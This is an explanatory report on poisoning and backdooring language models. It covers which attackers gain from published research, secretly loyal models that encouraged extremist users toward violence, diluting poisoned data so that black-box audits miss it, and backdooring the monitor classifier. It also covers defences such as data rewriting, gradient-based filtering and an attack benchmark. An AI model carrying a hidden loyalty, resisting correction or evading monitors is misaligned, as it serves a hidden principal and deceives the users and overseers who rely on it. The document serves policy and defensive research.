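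Reese and colleagues were more cautious in the January 2026 TrojAI report, writing that nobody was yet seeing hidden triggers in the wild and that most public cases were academic demonstrations or fairly simple attempts. They had also run TrojAI's detectors on models from public download sites and found no coordinated attack on a widely used system. That search is weaker evidence than it sounds, since they also considered traditional detectors obsolete for large language models.

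Web authors could, at least in principle, use one subtle method. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) made language models learn secret responses to secret prompts that appeared nowhere in the training data. Poisoned tokens made up less than 0.005 per cent of the pretraining text. The researchers wanted to help dataset owners prove that somebody had trained on their data, but an attacker could use the technique for other purposes.

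*Winter Soldier* contradicts the common assumption that an attacker needs control of fine-tuning data to hide the target behaviour. However, the researchers chose the poisoned text by gradient-based optimisation, which uses a model's own calculations to work out which changes to the text would have the desired effect. That takes far more skill than posting nonsense. If the same share of poisoned tokens (up to 0.005%) were necessary for a dataset of 11 trillion tokens, the attacker would also have to get up to 550 million tokens into it.

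### Suppliers gain a working method

The rival view is that well-placed attackers gain most, because the subtlest methods usually need control of fine-tuning data. Suppose the seed merchant buys a small company that sells training examples to the gardening firm. He no longer has to worry about crawlers, but the firm will read his examples, and any that praise his seed would give him away. With Phantom Transfer, he could send useful answers to everyday requests, with no mention of seed, and the assistant might still come to prefer his brand.

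A dishonest supplier of training data could learn a lot from the details that Draganov and colleagues report. In one test, a student model trained on 5,000 poisoned answers to very open-ended requests, such as a request for a story, named the target more than 50 per cent of the time. The rate was below 20 per cent after training on 5,000 poisoned answers to moderately open-ended requests. The supplier would therefore try to sell stories rather than arithmetic. The researchers also tried 30 public figures as targets, from scientists to world leaders. The attack worked for many of them, but its strength varied unpredictably, so the supplier would need some trial runs.

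A vendor can use this method more easily than a single contractor can. Openly bad examples can work in small numbers, as 90 did in Souly and colleagues' experiment on GPT-3.5-turbo. One contractor could write that many, but a reviewer might notice them. The hidden methods avoid that problem but need a much larger share of the data. Even in Clarke and colleagues' experiment, where clean data strengthened the backdoor, the poison made up about 5 per cent of the mixture that worked best on German. One contractor among thousands is unlikely to supply that much.

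Some outsiders can also reach post-training data, although Banerjee and Aarne say that attacking it mostly requires inside access because most of it is private. Li and colleagues point out that developers increasingly train agents on public repositories and on recordings of agents at work. An attacker can plant a trigger where the agents operate, and the recordings will then include the bad behaviour. When researchers screened data poisoned this way, standard safety tools classed every example as harmless. Banerjee and Aarne mention that users can also coax a chatbot into biased answers and then give those answers a thumbs-up, hoping that the developer will train on the ratings.

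Attackers who publish open models have the easiest access, since almost anyone can upload a model. But users often fine-tune the models they download, which can remove a backdoor. Zhan and colleagues showed how to prepare a backdoor to survive fine-tuning. A publisher could have worked this out alone, but only by running many experiments.

Published results most help attackers who have access to training data or a public following for their models, but lack the research skills to invent a method. A dishonest vendor fits this description better than a web author, who still lacks access, or a researcher at an AI company, who could run the same experiments at work. There are far more web authors, so publication may lead to more attempts among them, but each attempt is much less likely to succeed.

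### Criminals, states and insiders have other options

Banerjee and Aarne don't rank criminals among the likely attackers, because ransomware and data theft pay better and take less skill. They do consider one scheme, in which a criminal biases a model towards certain shares and buys them before investors act on the model's advice. The criminal would have to guess how much traders rely on the model, and regulators might notice the purchases.

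Their argument is convincing for the leading companies' models but weaker for open ones, where uploading a doctored model takes few resources and criminals could use a backdoor to steal passwords. But criminals can already steal through uploaded files without poisoning a model. Reese and colleagues report that some have uploaded files that look like models but run malicious code on the victim's computer. Research on durable backdoors will matter more to criminals if download sites start blocking these files effectively.

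Banerjee and Aarne consider states the most likely attackers. States can produce poison in bulk, break into companies and recruit employees, though they risk sanctions or retaliation if somebody traces the attack to them. Countries with capable spies but no leading AI laboratories gain the most from reading Hu and colleagues' comparison of triggers, because a country with its own leading laboratories could repeat the comparison on larger models and keep the results to itself.

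Insiders may have an easier option than poisoning. In Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a research note on secret loyalties, the author suspects that AI companies don't yet reliably stop someone from replacing a deployed model with another. An insider who can do that can train a disloyal model separately and swap it in, without hiding anything in the original model's training data. If companies prevent such swaps, papers on hidden data will become more useful to insiders.

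Reese and colleagues' list of insider incidents also suggests that few insiders have used poisoning so far. Most of the incidents are alleged thefts of code or trade secrets from companies such as Tesla and Google. The exception is an intern at ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, who allegedly sabotaged model training by altering code. Details are scarce, but changing the code would have been more direct than writing poisoned examples.

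### Secret loyalties

The attackers with the best access may want something more ambitious than a backdoor. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon, Lamerton and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that serves a particular actor (the "principal"), such as a foreign state or a company executive, without its operators, auditors or users knowing. The paper's definition covers only loyalties that somebody plants on purpose.

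The summary *A research agenda for secret loyalties* classifies these models by how often the loyalty is active and how freely the model chooses what to do about it. The merchant's original backdoor is narrow in both respects, because the assistant only recommends his seed, and only when a walled garden comes up. A broadly loyal assistant would look for ways to help him in every conversation. It might discourage gardeners from saving their own seed, or favour his company when the firm asked it to compare suppliers.

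Durability and concealment matter more for secret loyalties than for any other attack. A model poisoned to produce gibberish can annoy users the first time it does so, but a secretly loyal model may be most useful to its principal after years of trusted use. In *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, Banerjee imagines an attacker who plants a loyalty nine months into a year of training. The last three months might remove it, so the attacker would also have to train the model to resist correction. The attacker could instead wait until the end of training, but companies keep updating models after release, and those updates might also remove the loyalty.

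The published results on durability may not apply to a broad loyalty. Sleeper agents' bad behaviour probably survived safety training because it seldom appeared during that training. A model that favoured its principal in every conversation would give the developer many chances to notice and correct it. An attacker therefore has to narrow the loyalty to make it last.

Behaviour alone is also poor evidence that somebody planted a loyalty in a model. In July 2025 users found that Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, sometimes consulted Musk's stated views before answering political questions. The company said this was unintended and came from the model's knowledge of who had made it. Finke and Casper (2026) report in *Corporate Loyalty* that some AI systems play down their own creators' controversies. A developer could cause such a bias deliberately or by accident.

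Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, built what they describe as the first experimental examples of narrow secret loyalties. They fine-tuned three open Qwen models to encourage users with extreme views to commit acts such as sabotage or political violence when this would benefit one particular politician. The 60,237 invented training conversations included some in which the model encouraged the user and others in which it refused because the user didn't hold extreme views or a different politician would benefit.

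In new conversations that met the conditions, all three models showed the loyalty about 70 per cent of the time. They showed it in at most 2.5 per cent of conversations without the right kind of user and 1 per cent of those about another politician. When the researchers left out the refusals, these last two figures rose to 22 and 19 per cent for the middle-sized model. The loyalty took far more examples to plant than a simple backdoor with a fixed phrase and a fixed reply, which needed fewer than 900 to work every time.

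The researchers then questioned the models without looking at their weights. Forethought had guessed in a note four months earlier that such audits could probably catch a secret loyalty in current models. But when the auditors didn't know the politician's name, none of their five standard techniques revealed the loyalty in any answer.

Banerjee argues that defenders can get round this by testing for each likely principal. He counts about 25 high-priority candidates, such as company heads and senior officials of hostile states, or up to 2,000 if the list includes every technical insider. Lamerton and Roger's results partly support him. When the auditors knew the principal's name, direct questions revealed the loyalty in 10 to 17 per cent of answers from the three main models. That is at least three of the 30 answers in each test, while untrained models gave no such answers.

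However, the method nearly failed when the researchers mixed the poisoned data with a larger share of ordinary conversations. At poisoning rates between 3.125 and 12.5 per cent, direct questions revealed the loyalty in at most one answer out of 30, although the models still showed it in 56 to 65 per cent of relevant conversations. A careful attacker could learn from this to dilute poisoned data with ordinary conversations.

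Inspecting the data worked better. A language model read 100 conversations from each diluted dataset and scored how concerning each one was. In the most diluted set, three got the top score, and one of those was poisoned. One is enough to start an investigation, but the numbers are tiny, and the poisoned conversations openly encouraged violence. A loyalty expressed through small favours would be harder to detect this way.

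Lamerton and Roger acknowledge that hidden-data methods might defeat this inspection. Draganov and colleagues say that secret loyalties motivated their work on Phantom Transfer, but their models learned only to prefer Reagan or Catholicism, which falls far short of acting on someone's behalf. Neither team has shown that innocent-looking data can teach a model a behaviour as complicated as the one Lamerton and Roger studied, so a would-be attacker still faces a difficult research problem.

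An insider might find it easier to attack the monitor, a classifier that screens the model's conversations for danger. Kwon and colleagues cite an experiment in which 32 poisoned examples were enough to plant a backdoor in such a classifier. An insider who could do this would not need to hide the model's behaviour so carefully.

Banerjee worries most about states and company leaders, who can employ researchers and so may have less need for published papers. An executive who wants a model loyal to himself is an exception, because he has to keep the plan secret and can hardly ask his staff to develop the method. A published method is therefore more valuable to him.

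### What a claim gives an attacker and what code adds

A paper's main claim can persuade an attacker to attempt poisoning and can give them a number to aim for. Its code and data can save them the work of making the attack succeed. Withholding the code reduces only this second kind of help.

Souly and colleagues withheld their code, but this gave little protection. Their gibberish backdoor came from Zhang and colleagues, who had promised to release scripts for it. The new information for an attacker was how few documents the attack needs, and anyone could read that in the abstract.

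With Phantom Transfer, by contrast, the published code gives an attacker more than the idea alone. A supplier who knew only that hidden preferences can pass through filtered answers would still have to work out how to instruct the teacher, what to filter and which requests to use. Draganov and colleagues' public code shows him how to do most of this, and he can replace their targets with his own. Code helps most with attacks like this one, which are cheap to run but have many steps that are easy to get wrong. It helps less with pretraining attacks, because someone who has the scripts must still pay to train a model before he can learn anything from them.

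Keeping code private may delay an attacker only briefly, because a good AI coding assistant can probably rebuild a fine-tuning experiment from the description in a paper. *AutoBackdoor* (2025) describes a system in which AI agents produce poisoned fine-tuning data for a range of tasks and models, and reports that existing defences worked poorly against it. Banerjee and Aarne expect AI tools to let many moderately skilled attackers do what once required a state's resources.

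An AI assistant can help a web author post more pages, but it can't win a supplier a contract or make a developer collect a particular page. As skill becomes easier to acquire, access to training data will account for more of the difference between attackers. This strengthens the view that attackers with good access gain most from published results.

Research on secret loyalties needs particular care because building a secretly loyal model is the hard part of the attack. One of the researchers behind the agenda suggests, in a comment on the summary, that teams could build such models and publish what they learn from studying them without explaining how they made them. Lamerton and Roger did explain how they made theirs, including the training settings and the value of including refusals. Those details help other researchers check whether a detector is responding to some quirk of how a model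 was built, as several of TrojAI's detectors were. But only people who build or test detectors need the full method, and a team could share it with them on request.

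## What defenders changed after the disclosures

Researchers who publish a poisoning attack usually argue that defenders need to know about it, but it is harder to establish whether defenders then responded. If a document cites a study and recommends its fixes, the study very probably influenced it. A change that only came later, such as Wikimedia's new exports, could have had another cause. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute were expressing a hope when they said that publishing the 250-document study would encourage defences.

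By that standard, the 2023 study of expired domains has had the clearest effect on official advice, while the later disclosures have most clearly affected research.

### Official guidance and law

In May 2025 the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI issued joint advice on protecting training data with their counterparts in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. *AI Data Security* cites a study by Carlini and colleagues and repeats its estimates of what it costs to poison an image dataset. The agencies recommend the same fixes as the study, including hashes for image lists and changes to the timing of snapshots. They also write that an attacker could poison as much as 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia, which is a common misreading of the study's best-known figure.

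Some of the advice concerns insiders. A firm should digitally sign a dataset when it arrives, and anyone who later changes the data should sign the change. Before each training run, a program checks the signatures, and if the check fails, the firm stops and looks for the alteration. An employee who slipped the seed merchant's documents into the gardening firm's data after the review would either cause the check to fail or leave his signature on the change. But if the documents were already there when the firm signed the dataset, the check would pass.

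The agencies also suggest that buyers ask suppliers to certify that their datasets and models are free of "known compromised data", which a supplier could honestly do without ever checking for poison.

Other recommendations now look weak against backdoors. The agencies advise adding clean data to "outnumber" a small number of poisoned examples, so that the model "forgets" them. Five months later, Souly and colleagues showed that clean data hardly dilutes a simple backdoor, and in Clarke and colleagues' experiments it strengthened one. The advice still makes sense against poison without a trigger, such as Poison Fountain's. The agencies also suggest watching how quickly a model's performance changes, since a sudden change is more likely to mean an attack than a gradual one. But a backdoored model may show no change until somebody uses the trigger.

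The guidance on securing AI data is voluntary. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) only "encouraged" government bodies, defence contractors and operators of critical infrastructure to review it. The guide is mainly for organisations that use AI, not for the companies that build the leading models. It describes filtering by those companies as "a best-effort endeavor" and says that prescribing exact methods is impractical.

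NIST describes its guidelines on attacks against machine learning as voluntary. The final version, from March 2025, cites Carlini and colleagues when it recommends using hashes to verify datasets, and warns that backdoors can survive additional safety training. NIST also notes that cleaning a dataset works best when the attacker controls a fairly large share of it, so attackers who poison more data to improve their chances also risk being discovered. The 250-document study made this less reassuring, because it suggests that poisoning a small share can be enough.

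A few of the defences NIST lists come with a mathematical guarantee. One kind splits the training data into separate parts, trains a model on each and has the models vote on the answer. Each poisoned example is in only one part, so *m* poisoned examples can change at most *m* votes. Each changed vote can take one from the leading answer and give one to its rival, so the leader is safe if it is ahead by more than 2*m* votes. To guarantee an answer against 250 poisoned documents, a developer would need a lead of more than 500 votes, and therefore at least 501 models, each trained on a tiny part of the data. That might be feasible for small image classifiers, but it would ruin a chatbot, which gets its abilities from training one model on as much text as possible.

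The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, goes further because it is law. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to have measures against data poisoning "where appropriate". It doesn't prescribe specific measures, and general-purpose chatbots aren't automatically high-risk. The disclosures from 2023 onwards can't have inspired the requirement, which was already in the European Commission's first draft in April 2021.

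China issued ethics guidelines for AI applications in May 2026. The legal scholar Zhang Linghan called them a "soft constraint" in an interview reported in the China Youth Daily feature *数据攻防战里的矛与盾* (张 and 王, 2026). She said that companies may legitimately promote their content to AI search tools, but that regulators can act against the use of technical means to make those tools produce false information.

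### Developers' own checks

The same feature describes how a Chinese team checks the data it uses to train a language model on a subject with little text online. The team looks for official sources first. When it uses open data, people check samples by hand, and a model scores the data for grammar, relevance, values, safety and factual accuracy. The team said it was worried that foreign models gave equivocal answers about ethnic questions, so its checks are not evidence that poisoning research changed anything.

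Such scores should catch gibberish, but probably not Phantom Transfer's answers, which are fluent and look harmless. Official sources can also be slanted, as Waight and colleagues found when they studied Chinese state media. 张 and 王 say that poisoning becomes dangerous when it reaches 2 to 3 per cent of a model's data. It may take that much to make a model confuse wolves with sheep, but a backdoor needs far less, so a developer who relied on the figure could miss one.

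Published research on emergent misalignment probably influenced Anthropic's use of inoculation prompting. The company has also tested its audits on models deliberately trained as saboteurs, but neither measure keeps poisoned text out of the training data.

Protecting a model from theft does not by itself protect it from poisoning. The security Anthropic added with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 was mainly meant to stop people stealing the model's weights. Tighter control over who can reach the company's systems may also hinder an insider who wants to alter data. But a company needs different alarms for the two threats, because a thief has to get a very large file out, while a poisoner only has to get a small one in.

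Developers have a good reason not to describe their filters in detail, because an attacker could build a copy and test poison on it. But secrecy makes it hard for customers to tell a careful company from a careless one. NSA, CISA and FBI suggest that developers provide evidence that their filters work, such as test results. A developer could publish the share of planted poison its filter caught and how much good data it threw away, without revealing how the filter works.

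### Rewriting the training text

Halloran and Bhatt, who cite *Sleeper Agents* as a reason for their work, published their method for rewriting fine-tuning data in May 2026. It has four steps:

1. Collect a library of harmless examples.
2. Use a small language model to turn every example, in the library and in the suspect dataset, into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
3. For each suspect example, find the library examples whose lists are most similar to its own.
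4. Show these to another language model along with the suspect example, and have it write a safe version. Train on that version instead of the original.

With the library, the average backdoor success rate was 30.7 per cent, compared with 40.2 per cent when the rewriting model had only its general instructions. Halloran and Bhatt also prove, under their assumptions, that harmless examples make a harmless result more likely. The theorem compares rewriting with and without the library, and does not bound how much poison gets through.

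They also tried the method on poison without a trigger. They added harmful examples to a fine-tuning dataset until these made up 2 per cent of it, and measured how often the trained model complied with harmful requests. The table gives both sets of results.

| Model | Backdoor success, no defence | Backdoor success, rewritten data | Compliance before poisoning | Compliance after poisoning | Compliance, rewritten data |
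|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 76.5% | 31.2% | 2.7% | 57.2% | 25.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 69.1% | 30.4% | 27.2% | 70.9% | 30.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 68.7% | 16.5% | 20.3% | 76.2% | 34.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.2% | 44.6% | 2.1% | 72.0% | 33.4% |

Rewriting prevented much of the damage, but the model's compliance with harmful requests still rose from 2 per cent to a third, and no developer would release such a model. These attacks were also relatively easy to defend against, because they taught openly harmful behaviour that the rewriting model could detect. Paraphrasing was less effective against Phantom Transfer, where the examples already looked harmless.

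Rewriting the data added a modest amount of time in Halloran and Bhatt's test. With an 8-billion-weight model, rewriting, training and testing took 6.5 minutes, compared with 4.7 without rewriting, an increase of 38.5 per cent. On a clean dataset, rewriting did not lower any model's average score on seven standard tests. But the data was rewritten only once and used for five rounds of training. Pretraining usually goes through most of its text about once, and with a single round, rewriting would have taken about as long as training. At that ratio, it could roughly double a leading developer's computing bill for its largest training run.

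The defender also has to trust the rewriting model. These experiments used a freely available model that somebody had altered so that it rarely refused requests, which is useful for handling harmful text. But because its output becomes the training data, it is a teacher like the one in the owl experiment, and it might pass a hidden preference to the student.

### Tracing harm to particular examples

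A filter that reads training examples can miss those that look innocent. Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, instead calculate what each example would do to a model. The team, which includes researchers at the data company DatologyAI, published the method in October 2026. It works like this:

1. For each training example, calculate the gradient, which shows how training on that example would change the model's weights.
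2. Calculate the gradients of a collection of unsafe answers in the same way.
3. Score each training example by how closely its gradient matches those of the unsafe answers.
4. Remove the examples with the highest scores and train on the rest.

Full gradients are far too large to store for a million examples. The researchers therefore shrink each layer's gradient to a table of 32 by 32 numbers and approximate the table by the product of two lists, *u* and *v*, with 32 numbers each. That takes 64 numbers instead of 1,024. If *u*′ and *v*′ are the lists for a second example, the similarity of the two examples is the sum over all layers of

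(*u* · *u*′)(*v* · *v*′).

For example, in a layer with shorter lists, let *u* = (1, 2), *v* = (3, 1), *u*′ = (2, 0) and *v*′ = (1, 1). The two products are 2 and 4, so this layer contributes 8. Multiplying out both tables and comparing them entry by entry gives the same answer but takes more work. The researchers also saved time by using only the last four blocks of layers in a small model. They scored all 939,343 examples in Tulu 3, a public post-training dataset, in about an hour on eight high-end AI chips.

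They removed the highest-scoring 20 per cent and fine-tuned three small models on what remained. Then they attacked the models with a program that searches for a string of characters which, added to a harmful request, makes a model comply. These are the attack's success rates:

| Model | Full dataset | 20% removed by a language-model judge | 20% removed by gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 47.3% | 37% |
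| Llama 3.2 1B | 38% | 39% | 30% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48% | 46% | 41% |

The judge, which read the examples, barely lowered the rate. The gradient method lowered it more and left the models' other abilities mostly intact. Reddy and colleagues report a reduction of "up to 22%" relative to the original rate. In the best case, the rate fell by about 11 percentage points.

However, nobody had deliberately poisoned Tulu 3, so this was a test of accidental harm. The researchers' closest test to an attack used the insecure code from the work on emergent misalignment. They collected harmful answers from two models that had become misaligned after training on that code, and compared the answers' gradients with those of 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure pieces of code. A randomly chosen insecure piece scored higher than a secure one 86.5 per cent of the time with a Mistral model but only 60.4 per cent with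 a Qwen model, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

In that test, the researchers needed answers from models that were already misaligned before they could look for the cause, so the method is more promising for investigating harm after it happens than for a first inspection. A defender also has to know what kind of harm to look for. Comparing the merchant's documents with violent or abusive answers would probably not reveal that the documents promote his seed.

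Published research clearly contributed to this work. Reddy and colleagues used code and a model that Betley and colleagues released, and they cite the 250-document study as a reason defenders increasingly need such tools.

The method could also help a poisoner. Reddy and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which another team used gradients to pick 100 harmless-looking examples and fine-tuned a model on them. Attacks on the model then succeeded more than 70 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent after training on 100 random examples. A dishonest supplier could sell the examples that a defender would remove. For Tulu 3, the supplier wouldn't need to calculate the scores, because the researchers released their filtered version and anyone can compare it with the original to find the removed examples.

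### A benchmark for attacks

Defenders can't easily compare results when every team invents its own attack, so *PoisonForge* (Sun, Suri and colleagues, May 2026) provides a standard set. Each attack makes a model insert a particular word, or a word of a particular kind, when it does a certain task. The merchant might use one to get his brand into every poem that the gardening assistant writes. The request for a poem sets off the attack, so it needs no secret trigger.

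The researchers added ten poisoned examples to 1,000 clean ones and fine-tuned 12 open models, with 2 to 32 billion weights, on the mixture. On average, the attacks succeeded 38.8 per cent of the time on the poem task and 22.0 and 12.3 per cent of the time on two storytelling tasks. With the most effective design for each model, the success rate on the poem task exceeded 70 per cent in 11 of the 12. The inserted words appeared in only about 0.5 per cent of answers to unrelated requests, and the models' scores on standard tests changed by about one point, so ordinary testing would probably miss the poisoning.

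Sun and colleagues left testing defences to future work, but they did find two training choices that matter. Their main experiments used LoRA, and in one comparison the average attack success rate was 43.1 per cent with LoRA and 4.7 per cent with full fine-tuning. The learning rate was ten times higher for LoRA, as is common practice, so LoRA itself may not explain the whole difference.

The second choice takes much less work. In fine-tuning, developers often train a model to predict only the answers in the dataset. When the researchers trained it to predict the requests as well, the average attack success rate fell from 38.6 to 17.7 per cent. A small company could try this by changing little more than a setting, though it would need to check that the model still did its normal work well.

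Attackers can use the benchmark too. Sun and colleagues released the programs that construct the poison, and they trained a classifier to predict from an attack's design whether its success would be high, medium or low. On two tasks left out of its training, the classifier was correct about 83 and 75 per cent of the time. It helps a defender decide which attacks to test first, but it can also help a supplier choose a design without paying for multiple training runs. The benchmark's benefit to defenders is mostly potential until somebody uses it to improve a defence.

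### Whether poisoning favours defenders

Anthropic's argument that poisoning somewhat favours defenders depends on the attacker having to act first. In some real attacks that NIST describes, the attacker didn't have to. In 2016, Twitter users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay in less than a day. Spammers sent millions of emails to confuse Gmail's spam filter, and someone submitted altered ransomware samples to VirusTotal, a service that identifies malicious files, so that it would misclassify them. All three systems kept learning from new data, so attackers could study a working system before designing their poisoned data. Developers update language models less often, so attackers have fewer chances to do this.

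Acting after the poisoner also helps little if the defender can't inspect the data. A person reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 275,000 years to read the 11 trillion tokens that NIST cites for a large model.

Computers are faster, but those who have the most of them benefit most. If the documents averaged 1,680 tokens, like those in the 250-document study, there would be about 6.5 billion of them. At the speed that Reddy and colleagues achieved, eight chips would need about ten months to score them all, and 8,000 chips would need about seven hours. The true times would probably be longer, since web pages may take more work than Tulu 3's examples. Reddy and colleagues also didn't test whether their method finds poison in pretraining data. If it does, a leading developer would probably have enough chips to run this kind of check, while a university group would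 not.

A small team would usually download a large model and fine-tune it anyway, and it could afford to use the new defences for that. But it would still have no practical way to inspect the original model's training data. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise organisations without the resources for proper checks to avoid web-crawled datasets, but most of the language models they could download were trained on web data. The agencies' other suggestion is to demand assurances from the model's developer. A company with three employees probably won't get them, though a defence ministry may.

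Small teams also tend to use LoRA, which was by far the more vulnerable method in PoisonForge. If they find poison in their fine-tuning data, they can remove it and repeat the fine-tuning at little cost. If the poison was in the pretraining data, only the original developer could afford to repeat the pretraining. The advantage Anthropic describes therefore belongs mainly to a developer that controls its data and can search it before training.

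Everyone else can follow NIST's suggestion to treat any model as untrusted and design the software around it accordingly. If a coding agent has no access to passwords, a backdoor meant to leak them will fail, whatever its trigger and however it got there. This precaution doesn't help when the harm is in the answer itself, as when the gardening assistant recommends the merchant's seed.
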